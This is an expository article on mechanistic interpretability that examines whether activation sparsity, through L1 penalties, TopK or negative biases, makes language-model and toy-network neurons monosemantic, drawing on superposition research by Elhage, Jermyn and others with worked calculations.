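# Activation sparsity and monosemanticity: whether making neurons fire rarely gives each one a single meaning

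## Neurons, features and what it means to fire rarely

A neural network has activation sparsity when only a few of its neurons are active on any one input. A neuron is monosemantic when it responds to a single property of the input, such as the text being in German. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, want to know whether activation sparsity makes neurons monosemantic. If every neuron in a language model had one meaning, they could find out what the model represents by examining its neurons one at a time. But many neurons in language models respond to several things with no apparent connection. One proposed remedy is to train the model so that its neurons fire rarely. The idea is that a neuron active on one word in a thousand is less likely to have a second meaning than a neuron active on half of all words.

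### What an MLP layer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, to which its layers add their results one after another. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another. Multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, work on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the standard MLP as

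MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here h is the residual stream at one position. The matrix W₁ turns it into a vector that is usually much longer, and the bias b₁ shifts each entry of that vector. The function σ then acts on every entry separately. In the simplest case σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. W₂ then brings the result back to the original length. A neuron is one entry of the vector that σ outputs, and the width of the layer is the number of neurons.

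Each neuron has one row of W₁ and one column of W₂. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) calls the row the neuron's key and the column its value. The key is an input pattern, and the better h matches it, the larger the number that goes into σ. If that number is positive, the neuron is active, and the layer adds the neuron's value to the residual stream in proportion to the activation. With ReLU, a neuron at zero adds nothing. So when eight neurons are active at a position, the layer's output there is the sum of eight terms plus a constant, however wide the layer is.

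In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain why one might expect individual neurons, rather than other directions in the same space, to have meanings. If the layer had no σ, one could rotate the middle vector in any way, undo the rotation in the next matrix, and have a network with exactly the same behaviour but completely different neurons, so no single entry could have a meaning of its own. ReLU prevents this because it acts on each entry separately. For example, it turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). Rotating (3, −1) by a quarter turn first gives (1, 3), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so undoing the rotation gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0). Elhage and colleagues say that a space with such special axes has a privileged basis, and they mostly reserve the word "neuron" for those axes. A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask what a neuron means, but it doesn't guarantee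 a neat answer.

Many newer models use a gated MLP, in which each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers that both depend on the input. The activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs push the residual stream in opposite directions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) therefore counts each gated neuron as two units, one for each sign.

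### Features and polysemantic neurons

Features are the things a neuron might stand for, but no definition of the term satisfies everyone. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and worked with the idea that a feature is a property that would have its own neuron in a large enough network. Barez and colleagues require a structure in the activations that predicts whether a concept is present and, when altered, changes the model's behaviour. A looser definition is enough here, in which a feature is a property of the input that the model represents or could usefully represent.

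A neuron is polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one such neuron in a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. The neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text, so you can't tell from its activity alone which of these the input contains.

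Other neurons in the same model are harder to classify. Neuron 470 responds to base64 strings, which are binary data written as letters and digits, and also to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. Neuron 489 responds to a mixture of non-English languages, which could count as several features or as the single feature "not in English". The classification depends partly on who is judging. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts with no natural human description, so a neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things could in principle be responding to one property that humans have no word for. That is a reason for caution about borderline cases, but it seems an unlikely explanation for the neuron that responds to citations and Korean.

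Polysemantic neurons also make some features hard to find. Bricken and colleagues looked for Arabic script among each neuron's 20 strongest examples and found only one such example, in one neuron. The model does represent Arabic script, but along a direction that draws on many neurons, at least 27 of them with a substantial weight.

### Superposition as one possible cause

The leading explanation for why training produces neurons like these is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The smallest case in Elhage and colleagues stores two features, x₁ and x₂, in a single number, h = x₁ − x₂, and recovers them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only x₁ is present, with strength 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the recovery is perfect. The same is true for x₂ alone. If both are present at 0.8, h is zero and the network recovers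 neither.

How well this works depends on how often the two features occur together. If each is present on half of all inputs, independently of the other, both are present on a third of the inputs that have either. If each is present on 1% of inputs, that share drops to about 0.5%, and one number can represent both features with hardly any mistakes. In larger cases, the features' directions are only nearly perpendicular, so one feature produces a faint false reading of others. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks learn slightly negative biases that push these readings below zero, where ReLU removes them.

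If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature, so superposition leads to polysemanticity. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, where the first feature activates the neurons with strengths (2, 1) and the second with strengths (1, 2). Both neurons are polysemantic because each responds to both features. But there are as many neurons as features, and simple arithmetic recovers both features. Twice the first neuron's activation minus the second's is three times the first feature, and the second feature can be recovered the same way.

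Polysemanticity is a property observed in a neuron, and superposition is a hypothesis about what causes it, though people often use the two words interchangeably. Barez and colleagues stress that the hypothesis is still unproven for large language models. They cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found that polysemantic neurons arose even when the features did not outnumber the neurons. Bricken and colleagues call superposition "one potential cause" of polysemanticity. They had trained models in which exactly one neuron fires at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. A method that removes superposition may therefore leave neurons polysemantic.

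### Sparse features, sparse activations, sparse weights

The word "sparse" turns up in this literature with different meanings, and two of them pull in opposite directions.

Feature sparsity is a property of the data. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens used to train Bricken and colleagues' model, so "text in Arabic script" is a sparse feature whatever network processes the text. Many features are far rarer. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people with only modest public profiles, including the researchers themselves, whose names presumably appear much less than once in a million tokens. Sparse features encourage superposition, for the reason shown in the two-feature example.

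Activation sparsity means that few of a network's neurons are active at once, or that each is rarely active. Elhage and colleagues proposed it as a remedy for superposition, using a penalty on activity during training. A neuron that serves four features, each present on 0.1% of tokens and never together, fires on 0.4% of tokens, four times as often as a neuron devoted to one of them. In Elhage and colleagues' account, superposition depends on features being rarer than neuron firings, so closing this gap should reduce the advantage of sharing neurons.

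A neuron can fire rarely and still have several meanings. If it fires on 0.4% of tokens, it might respond to one feature that appears on 0.4% of tokens or to four features that each appear on 0.1%, and its firing rate would be the same in both cases.

Weight sparsity means that most connections between units are zero, which limits what a neuron reads from and writes to, but not how often it fires. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a neuron in a weight-sparse model whose strongest positive activations are on speech verbs such as "announced" and "whispered", and whose strongest negative ones are on "is" and "are". These activations are measured before the nonlinearity, GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that maps strongly negative numbers to nearly zero, so the response to "is" and "are" almost disappears after it. The neuron's average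 activation before GELU is −2.0, which GELU also maps to nearly zero, so the neuron's output is small on a typical token too, although weight sparsity doesn't require this.

### Few neurons per token, or few tokens per neuron

Activation sparsity is also ambiguous, since it can mean that few neurons are active on each input or that each neuron is active on few inputs. In a table with a row for every token, a column for every neuron, and a tick wherever a neuron is active on a token, the first meaning gives few ticks in each row and the second gives few ticks in each column. The columns matter most for monosemanticity because each one shows everything a neuron responds to, but several methods for making a network sparse control the number of ticks in each row.

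If K out of N neurons are active on every token, the average neuron fires on K/N of the tokens. Korznikov and colleagues' main model, a small transformer they trained on children's stories, allows 8 active neurons out of 8,192 in each MLP layer, which gives an average of about 0.1%. But individual neurons can fire much more or less often than the average. The same 8 neurons could fire on every token while the other 8,184 never fired, and each token would still have 8 active neurons. Nor does rare firing by each neuron guarantee that few are active on every token. If every neuron fired only on the same one token in a thousand, all 8,192 would be active on that token.

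Trained networks fall between these extremes, and counting dead neurons measures part of the spread. Korznikov and colleagues count a neuron as dead if it fires on fewer than one token in a million, about a thousandth of the average rate. In their model with 8 active neurons out of 8,192, 3.5% are dead, even though the training procedure reset any neuron that fired on fewer than five tokens in a million. With 16 active out of 16,384, the average rate is the same, but 15.7% are dead. With 8 out of 16,384, 22.9% are dead. Because dead neurons account for almost none of the firing, the others in these wider models fire more often than K/N on average.

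Researchers have several ways of making neurons fire less. An L1 penalty adds the sum of absolute activations, times a constant, to the training loss. It penalizes the size of activations and only indirectly their number, so halving an activation and doubling its outgoing weights lowers the penalty without changing the output. TopK keeps the K largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. With competition, strongly activated neurons suppress weaker ones in the same layer, but the number that stay active isn't fixed. A negative bias acts as a threshold, so a neuron with a bias of −2 fires only when its match with the input exceeds 2. In the table, TopK and competition act along the rows, a bias acts down a column, and L1 acts on the whole table.

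### Strong activations and the full range

Testing whether a neuron has a single meaning requires judging what it responds to. Researchers usually collect the inputs on which it fires most strongly and look for a common theme, but this can be badly misleading. For example, a neuron might fire at strength 10 on a hundred tokens, all in academic citations, and at strength 2 on nine hundred tokens of various kinds outside citations. Its top hundred examples would all come from citations, even though 90% of its firings and 64% of its total activation have nothing to do with them.

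Elhage and colleagues saw this pattern in toy networks whose features they had defined. Many neurons there had a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for one or more secondary ones, so the strongest activations seemed to reflect a single feature while the weaker ones were mixed. For language models, Bricken and colleagues report that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if one checks only the top examples. They therefore divided the range between zero and the maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. One team member scored the examples without knowing whether they came from neurons or from the units of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few units of a large dictionary. The median score was 0 for neurons, meaning that the scorer could not even form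 a hypothesis, and 12 for the autoencoder's units. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The comparison used one scorer and 162 units, but the gap is very wide.

The autoencoder's units have the same problem to a lesser degree. When the unit for Arabic script is barely active, 25% of the tokens are in Arabic script, compared with 98% when its activation is above 5. Bricken and colleagues argue that the top of the range deserves the most attention because strong activations change the model's predictions most. This argument is fair for any single token but weaker for the neuron as a whole, because weak activations can be far more numerous.

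In a far larger model, Google's Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with the units of a transcoder, a separate sparse network that learns to imitate how an MLP layer turns inputs into outputs. They used an automated test of how distinguishable each unit's examples are. On the strongest activations, the neurons scored about as well as the transcoder's units, but when the examples came from across the whole range, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the transcoder's. A neuron's broader activations formed several coherent clusters, so the weaker ones weren't noise. The same neurons can therefore seem about as monosemantic as the transcoder's units or clearly less so, depending on which activations are sampled, and scores from studies that sample differently aren't comparable. Korznikov and colleagues, for instance, have a language model describe each neuron from its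 top examples and then test the description on active examples drawn in proportion to their strength. That sample includes some weak activations but favours strong ones.

Sparsity makes the difficulty worse because it often suppresses weak activations first. A neuron may look cleaner after training because it has lost its secondary meanings, or because they now activate it only at levels few people examine. Korznikov and colleagues raise this concern about SoLU, an activation function that makes neurons compete. Lower activity, they warn, can hide polysemanticity without removing it.

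## Toy networks with a penalty on activity

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so it's hard to check whether a training method has removed a neuron's extra meanings or only hidden them. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training small networks on artificial inputs whose features they had defined. They saw superposition appear as those features became rarer, and proposed an L1 penalty on the hidden layer to remove it.

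### Storing features in too few dimensions

Each input is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature's number is zero with probability S, and otherwise it takes a random value between 0 and 1, so a high S means sparse features. The network compresses the list x into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden space. The decoder reuses the same weights, so the dot product of two columns measures how much each feature interferes with the other's output. Training minimizes the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance the researchers assign to feature i.

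In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features and two hidden dimensions. With dense features, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network represented four features as two pairs of exactly opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

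The reason is a balance between two terms in the loss. Representing a feature reduces the error on that feature, but any overlap with other features adds to their errors. Without the output ReLU, positive and negative overlaps increase the loss equally, and a linear network never lowers its loss by representing more than m features. With the ReLU, a negative false reading becomes zero and adds no error as long as only one feature is present. In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, for example, each feature produces a false reading of 0.31 in its two neighbours, which a negative bias can cancel, and −0.81 in the other two, which the ReLU cancels. The remaining errors come mainly from features that occur together, which rarely happens when features are sparse.

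The case of two equally important features and one hidden dimension is simple enough to work out by hand. If each feature is present with probability p, a network that stores one feature and always outputs the average value of the other has an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4. A network that stores both as an antipodal pair with no biases makes errors only when both are present, and its expected loss is p²/3. The antipodal pair has a lower loss when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. At p = 1%, its loss is about a hundred times smaller.

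Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, studied how many features can be present at once before this kind of decoder, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), fails to identify them correctly. If the directions are spread out well, it can identify any combination of up to roughly √m features, and almost all random combinations of as many as m/log n, up to a constant. In their example of 50 features in 25 dimensions, their theorem guarantees success for any three features, but the decoder correctly identifies six in the case they plot. They treat features as either present or absent, which avoids the problem that a threshold can also delete weak features.

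### Turning hidden dimensions into neurons

The hidden space of this network has no privileged basis, so its m hidden numbers aren't neurons. To get neurons, Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU on the hidden layer as well, so that h = ReLU(Wx). They used ten features and five neurons, with each feature three-quarters as important as the one before. They trained 1,000 networks for each one they displayed and kept the one with the lowest loss, because such small networks were hard to optimize. The neurons were monosemantic when the features were dense. As the features became sparser, more neurons became polysemantic, and at some levels of sparsity one network had both kinds.

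The hidden ReLU also rules out the simplest way of sharing a neuron, which is to store an antipodal pair, because the neuron outputs zero when only the feature with the negative weight is present. Features in these networks typically correspond to sets of neurons instead. Four neurons, for example, form six pairs, so six features could each use a different pair. Every neuron would then respond to three features, but the combination of active neurons would identify a feature that appeared alone.

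Copying the input is an odd task for such a network because the hidden ReLU only makes it harder. If the hidden layer has biases, training makes them positive, which keeps the neurons in the range where the ReLU leaves its input unchanged. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks to compute absolute values, which requires the ReLU. A network without superposition needs two neurons for each feature, one for positive values and one for negative values, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features. With 100 sufficiently sparse features, a 40-neuron network represented more than 40 of them. The neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic.

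Some neurons were shared unequally between two features, a pattern called asymmetric superposition. In this pattern, a neuron reads one feature with weight 2 and another with weight −½, and writes to their outputs with weights ½ and 2. If the first feature is 1, the neuron correctly outputs 1 for it but also outputs a false 4 for the second, which another neuron suppresses. If the second feature is −1, the neuron correctly outputs 1 for it and a false value of only 0.25 for the first.

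### What an L1 penalty does to a feature

Elhage and colleagues say they can easily remove superposition from their toy networks by adding an L1 penalty, λ‖h‖₁, to the training loss, though this raises the loss. They interpret the penalty as deleting features below some importance, especially those that don't line up with a neuron. They report neither the penalty strength λ nor the rise in loss, which is a reason to work out whether the claim should hold.

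The penalty favors aligning features with single neurons because spreading a feature's unit vector over several neurons increases the sum of its activations. A unit vector along one neuron gives activations of (1, 0), which sum to 1. One shared equally between two neurons gives (0.71, 0.71), which sum to 1.41. Both vectors have length 1, so the decoder recovers the feature equally well, but the penalty is 41% higher for the shared one. Sharing equally among k neurons multiplies the penalty by √k.

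Elhage and colleagues don't derive the importance threshold, but a short calculation gives it for a single isolated feature. Suppose that the feature has importance I, a neuron to itself with weight w, and no bias. When its value is x, the neuron's activation is wx and the output is w²x. The squared error is I(1 − w²)²x², and x² averages 1/3 for values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average activation is w/2. So each time the feature is present, the expected cost is

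C(w) = I(1 − w²)²/3 + λw/2

Dropping the feature means setting w to zero, which gives a total loss of I/3. Keeping it gives a lower total loss only if some w satisfies λ < (2I/3)(2w − w³). The right-hand side has a maximum of about 0.73·I, at w = √(2/3) ≈ 0.82. If λ is larger than that maximum, the network does better without the feature.

Whether the penalty discards a feature depends on the feature's importance, not on how often it occurs. Both the error and the penalty arise only when the feature is present, so its frequency scales both equally. An isolated feature found on one token in a million therefore has the same threshold as an equally important one found on every tenth token. A bias would let the network output the average value of a dropped feature, which would slightly reduce the error from dropping common features.

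If two neurons share the feature equally, the threshold falls to 0.73·I/√2, or about 0.51·I. Between 0.51·I and 0.73·I, the feature is worth keeping only if it is more closely aligned with a single neuron. The penalty also favors monosemanticity when one neuron can represent two equally important features that are never present together. With no penalty and no biases, every split with w₁² + w₂² = 1 gives the same loss, so a polysemantic neuron does as well as a monosemantic one. The penalty is proportional to w₁ + w₂, which is smallest among these splits when the neuron represents only one feature. These simple cases support Elhage and colleagues' claim.

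It doesn't hold for their original network, which has no ReLU on the hidden layer. When only one feature is present, two features that share a hidden dimension in opposite directions have the same penalty as two features with separate dimensions. When both are present, the shared dimension's penalty is on average only about a third as large. L1 can rotate such pairs to align with the axes, but it doesn't favor splitting them up before λ is large enough to delete them.

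The threshold depends on the encoder and decoder sharing their weights. In an ordinary MLP they are separate, so training can avoid the penalty by rescaling them, unless something else limits the weights. Training may also fail to reach the best solution. With a penalty, w = 0 is always a local minimum, because a tiny weight increases the penalty more than it reduces the error. At λ = 0.1·I, a feature's weight shrinks to zero if it starts below about 0.04, even though the network would do much better by representing the feature. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), citing Lecomte and colleagues, notes that L1 can also lock in accidental overlaps.

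### How much superposition is worth

Elhage and colleagues expected monosemanticity to put serious models at a large disadvantage. They suggest that a network with superposition may perform as well as a monosemantic one with several times as many neurons, though the gap could be smaller if measured in computation instead of neurons. Mathematical work from 2026 supports them on the size of the disadvantage, at least for storage.

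*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves bounds on how much a similar network can reduce the loss when all features are equally important and each is present with probability p. Without superposition, the reduction is at most of order pm, because each of the m dimensions recovers at most one feature. With superposition and a cubic activation function, it can reach order pm³ if features are sparse enough. For example, with ten dimensions and features present on fewer than one input in a thousand, the network could recover about 1,000 features instead of about 10, ignoring constants. The proof applies to networks without biases whose activation function is an odd power, such as the cube, but not to ReLU networks. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner also doubt that ordinary training finds the intricate arrangement of directions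 that achieves the larger reduction.

Guo, Liu and Gore (*Emergent phases of superposition*, 2026) kept the ReLU and trained networks with 10,000 equally important features, an average of 50 of which were present in each input. For networks wide enough to represent every feature, they derived an approximate formula in which the loss is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, m. At 1,000 dimensions, the formula gives a loss of about 0.0009. A network that gave 1,000 features a dimension each and ignored the other 9,000 would have a loss of about 0.006, nearly seven times as much. The formula is accurate only in a limit of very large networks, so the ratio is rough, but the result doesn't depend on an unusual activation function.

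### Whether a small reduction is nearly free

Elhage and colleagues also made a more hopeful argument. If a trained network has found the amount of superposition that minimizes its loss, the loss must be flat there, because otherwise slightly more or slightly less superposition would lower it. A small reduction should therefore barely raise the loss, and they expected an L1 penalty to achieve it without any change to the architecture.

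For an isolated feature, the best weight without a penalty is 1. At λ = 0.1·I it falls by about 2%, and the reconstruction error rises to only 0.15% of the error from dropping the feature. For small λ this error is roughly proportional to λ², so halving the penalty divides it by about four.

But the change is also small, and the neuron still responds to the feature almost as strongly as before. If a neuron responds to both Korean text and citations, shrinking both responses by 2% doesn't make it easier to interpret. Making it monosemantic requires removing one response entirely, and the flatness of the loss near its minimum doesn't determine how much such a large change would raise the loss. A weak penalty does delete the least important features, those with importance below about 1.4λ, and losing them raises the loss only slightly. Some improvement with little added loss is therefore plausible.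 But this argument is no reason to expect that a penalty that adds little loss will separate two important features that share a neuron.

### Whether superposition can disappear completely

Elhage and colleagues hoped that phase changes would offer a way to remove superposition completely. They varied the sparsity of the features and the importance of one feature relative to the others, and found what looked like sharp boundaries between ignoring that feature, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension. If superposition disappears abruptly at a boundary, then pushing a network across that boundary should eliminate it.

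Part of this sharpness comes from the method. Their theoretical model of two features in one dimension compares three fixed settings of the weights, and switching between fixed settings always produces a jump. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' article, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case without fixing the weights in advance, though he left out the biases. He found that one transition was continuous, with the best weights changing smoothly as sparsity changed, while another still appeared to be a jump. Results from trained networks can also be misleading. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a repeat of the sparsity experiment in which some networks seemed to show superposition even though they had enough dimensions for every feature. These networks had trained for too few steps to learn rare features. When they were trained for 8,000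 steps instead of 1,500, every feature had its own dimension.

Other toy networks give mixed results. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) used quadratic activations and found that many features received either a full dimension or nothing, which fits the idea of sharp boundaries. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that discrete phase changes disappeared as the number of experts (the model's separate blocks of neurons) increased.

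Guo and colleagues found a phase transition as they widened their networks, but it separated networks that represent some features from networks that represent all of them. The share of features represented rose continuously to 100%. The number represented was always greater than the number of dimensions, so both phases had superposition. The networks had no activity penalty, so this doesn't rule out removing superposition with one, but it shows that a phase transition can occur without a superposition-free network on either side.

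The original phase diagram is also hard to use in practice because its two axes, feature sparsity and relative importance, are properties of the data and the task. Someone training a language model can't make Arabic script more common in the world's text to cross a boundary. A developer can control the penalty, though, and raising it can delete an isolated feature abruptly. As λ passes 0.73·I, the feature's best weight jumps from about 0.82 to zero.

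Suppose a network has ReLU neurons and sparse, equally common features of differing importance, and each of the most important features has its own neuron. A penalty slightly above 0.73 times the importance of the next feature makes that feature and every less important one not worth representing, however the network distributes them among its neurons. The network still represents the features with their own neurons, but it outputs the weakest of them at only about two-thirds of their true strength. This supports Elhage and colleagues' hope for complete removal in the toy setting.

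Language is a less convenient case because its features differ enormously in frequency. Frequent features have an advantage when space is limited, and Guo and colleagues' networks were more likely to represent them. The L1 threshold, however, does not depend on frequency. A rare feature that matters a lot when it appears may therefore have no neuron of its own and yet survive a penalty that removes common, less important features. Even in the convenient case, a network with m neurons ends up with at most m features, so keeping every feature requires at least as many neurons as features.

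## Toy networks with enough neurons for every feature

Elhage and colleagues' networks had too few neurons for each feature to have its own. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks with 1,024 neurons for 512 features. Some still ended up with mostly polysemantic neurons, while others had a separate neuron for nearly every feature and reached the same loss.

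### Untangling 512 features from 64 numbers

Each feature is present on 1 input in 64, with a random strength between 0 and 1, so an average input contains eight features. A fixed random matrix P compresses the list of 512 feature values, f, into 64 numbers, and the network receives only those:

x = Pf

h = ReLU(L₁x + b)

y = L₂h

The features are therefore already in superposition when they reach the network, much as they would be in a language model's residual stream. L₁ and L₂ are separate weight matrices, and b holds one bias per neuron. Researchers can change the number of neurons without changing the input, which wasn't possible in Elhage and colleagues' simplest networks.

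Jermyn and colleagues trained these networks on three tasks. In the main task, called the feature decoder, the network has to recover the original 512 values. In the second, it has to output a different random compression of the same features, also 64 numbers long. In the third, it receives the compressed difference between two lists of features and has to output the absolute value of each feature's difference.

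To score a neuron, they presented the 512 features one at a time at full strength and calculated

r = (largest response to any one feature) / (sum of responses to all features)

A neuron that responds to only one feature has r = 1, one that responds equally to two has r = 0.5, and one that responds equally to all 512 has r ≈ 0.002. A neuron counted as monosemantic if r was above 0.999, meaning its responses to the other 511 features totaled at most about a thousandth of its main response.

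### Equal losses and different neurons

In one set of decoder runs, Jermyn and colleagues started the biases near zero and varied only the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the weights. The runs reached practically the same loss, but those with higher learning rates had many more monosemantic neurons.

In the run with the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. The remaining four had neurons with r between 0.9 and 0.999. In total, 513 neurons were monosemantic, about half of the layer. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to most of the 512 features, and the team couldn't work out what those neurons were computing.

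None of these runs had a penalty on activity. Their losses were also equal, so when neurons are plentiful, monosemanticity needn't cause the large performance disadvantage that Elhage and colleagues expected. The number of monosemantic neurons mostly stopped changing once the loss levelled off, so Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suspect that the runs settled into separate minima of the loss. They didn't test whether a path of equally low loss connects the solutions.

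The networks also differed in their biases, which turned out to be useful. Monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while polysemantic neurons had positive ones.

### How a negative bias filters interference

In this task, a negative bias sets a threshold that filters out false readings caused by the compression. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/8, so a neuron tuned to one feature also picks up about an eighth of the strength of every other feature present, with a random sign. With eight other features present at random strengths, the false reading is typically √(8/3)/8, or about 0.2.

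The feature is present on only 1 input in 64, so a weak reading is probably false. If the false readings roughly follow a bell curve, the feature is present about 6% of the time when the reading is 0.4, about 40% at 0.6, and about 95% at 0.8. The trained networks behave much as this estimate suggests. When Jermyn and colleagues plotted outputs against the strength of a single feature, the monosemantic neurons began to contribute at a strength of about 0.4. Where a feature had two monosemantic neurons, the output bent again at about 0.8, above which it stayed close to the true strength. The second neuron therefore let the network treat likely features differently from nearly certain ones. In a network trained on features four times as rare, interference was less common, and the two bends moved down to about 0.3 and 0.6.

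The same estimate shows that a neuron with a high score r can still fire when its feature is absent. With a threshold of 0.4, a neuron would respond to hardly any other single feature, because even the largest of 511 random overlaps is usually a little below 0.4. Its r would therefore be 1 or very close. But several other features together can still push it over the threshold, and because its own feature is so rare, these false alarms would outnumber its correct firings by more than two to one. Calling the neuron monosemantic is still reasonable, because the false alarms would be weak and would come from random mixtures of features instead of a second consistent meaning.

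### Starting training with silent neurons

If monosemantic neurons have negative biases, starting with negative biases might produce more of them. Jermyn and colleagues shifted the initial biases to about −1. They estimate that the typical input to a neuron at the start of training is about 1/8, too small to overcome that bias, so every neuron was silent. Silent ReLU neurons have no effect on the output, so training had no gradient to improve them. The team therefore applied weight decay to the biases alone, which gradually pulled them towards zero until neurons began to fire and learn. They switched the decay off for the second half of training so that the final network would be a minimum of the original loss.

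This probably works because each neuron at first fires only on the inputs that happen to match its weights best. Training then strengthens its response to those inputs before the neuron responds to much else.

With this procedure, decoder networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, and their loss was about the same as before or slightly better. With ReLU, the exact starting value mattered little below about −1/8. In these networks, 30% to 50% of the neurons were monosemantic, or 0.6 to 1 per feature. Starting values closer to zero gave far fewer monosemantic neurons. GELU networks did best in a narrow range around −1, near the lowest point of the GELU curve. The team also tried SoLU, but it behaved so differently that they stopped without clear results.

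The procedure also gave roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature on the second task, where the network never has to output individual features. On the absolute value task, the more monosemantic networks had lower losses, but producing them reliably required a high learning rate or slower decay as well as a negative starting bias. Jermyn and colleagues think this task takes longer to learn, so fast decay moves the biases out of the useful range before the neurons have specialized. They call the method somewhat fragile for this reason, and suggest penalizing biases that move away from a negative target value instead of relying on their starting values.

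### Comparison with an L1 penalty

Elhage and colleagues proposed an L1 penalty on activations as a remedy. The penalty changes the loss that training minimizes, whereas the starting bias changes only which minimum of the original loss training finds. Jermyn and colleagues trained decoder networks with several strengths of L1 and compared them with a network that had a negative starting bias and no penalty. The best L1 network was about as monosemantic as the network with the negative starting bias and had a similar or slightly higher loss.

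Both methods needed tuning. A strong L1 penalty made the decoder less accurate, and a weak one left more neurons polysemantic. With the negative bias, fast decay left more neurons polysemantic and slow decay lengthened training. At suitable strengths, L1 produced monosemantic neurons. This is encouraging because these networks have separate input and output weights, which training could have rescaled to avoid the penalty.

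The paper is inconsistent about the L1 networks' starting bias, which is zero in the main text but −1 in the table of training settings. If the table is right, the experiment tested L1 only in combination with the negative bias and doesn't show how well L1 works alone. Jermyn and colleagues suggest that developers could use the two methods together.

### The neurons that stayed polysemantic

Even the most monosemantic networks kept a small group of neurons that responded to many features. In the runs with a negative starting bias, 65 neurons ended with positive biases whatever the learning rate, one more than the 64 numbers in the input. With 32 input numbers there were 33 such neurons, and with 128 there were 130.

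Together, these neurons compute a nearly linear function that raises each feature's output slightly in proportion to the feature's strength. This improves the decoder's guesses because even a weak reading might be real, so the best estimate is a little above zero. As in Elhage and colleagues' copying networks, positive biases keep the neurons' inputs mostly above zero, where the ReLU is linear. A linear function of 64 numbers needs only about 64 neurons, which explains the group's size, though Jermyn and colleagues couldn't explain the one extra neuron.

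They measured the slope of this function at between 0.09 and 0.16 for most features, close to the 0.125 expected from the best linear map. When such a map copies 512 features through 64 dimensions, it fully preserves 64 directions and loses the rest, so it returns on average 64/512 of each feature.

A single network can contain both monosemantic neurons that fire rarely and polysemantic neurons that are active most of the time. A shortage of neurons doesn't explain the polysemantic ones, since a direct linear connection from input to output could replace them without using any neurons.

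### Adding neurons

Jermyn and colleagues also varied the width, starting from 16 neurons. The loss fell as they added neurons, but it nearly stopped falling once there were about as many neurons as features. The number of monosemantic neurons kept rising beyond that point, but their share of the layer was highest at one neuron per feature, possibly because the widest networks needed more training than they got.

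Width alone wasn't enough. Networks whose biases started near zero had fewer monosemantic neurons than networks of the same width whose biases started near −1. With negative starting biases, a large fraction of neurons was monosemantic even when there were fewer neurons than features. The effect on the loss depended on the width:

| Neurons (for 512 features) | Loss with a negative starting bias, compared with a starting bias near zero |
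|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | No visible difference |
| 256, 384 and 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Lower |

Jermyn and colleagues say that monosemanticity did not increase the loss even with fewer neurons than features, which is slightly too strong given the middle row of the table. The table fits their tentative view that polysemantic neurons compensate for a network having too few neurons for its task.

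Extra neurons also need more computation. The team tried to offset this by removing a random set of connections before training and leaving them out throughout, a method they call naive sparsity. It raised the loss so much that ordinary dense layers did better for the same amount of computation. The method is a crude form of weight sparsity, because the choice of connections had nothing to do with the task. Its failure has no bearing on activation sparsity, which the L1 penalty and the negative biases produce.

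### When too many features appear at once

The networks were most monosemantic when each feature was present in about 1 in 32 inputs, which put about 16 features in each input. The number of monosemantic neurons fell as features became more frequent, and almost none were left when an input contained about 128 features, twice as many as the 64 input numbers. The decline was gradual and showed no sign of the abrupt transition that Elhage and colleagues had hoped to exploit.

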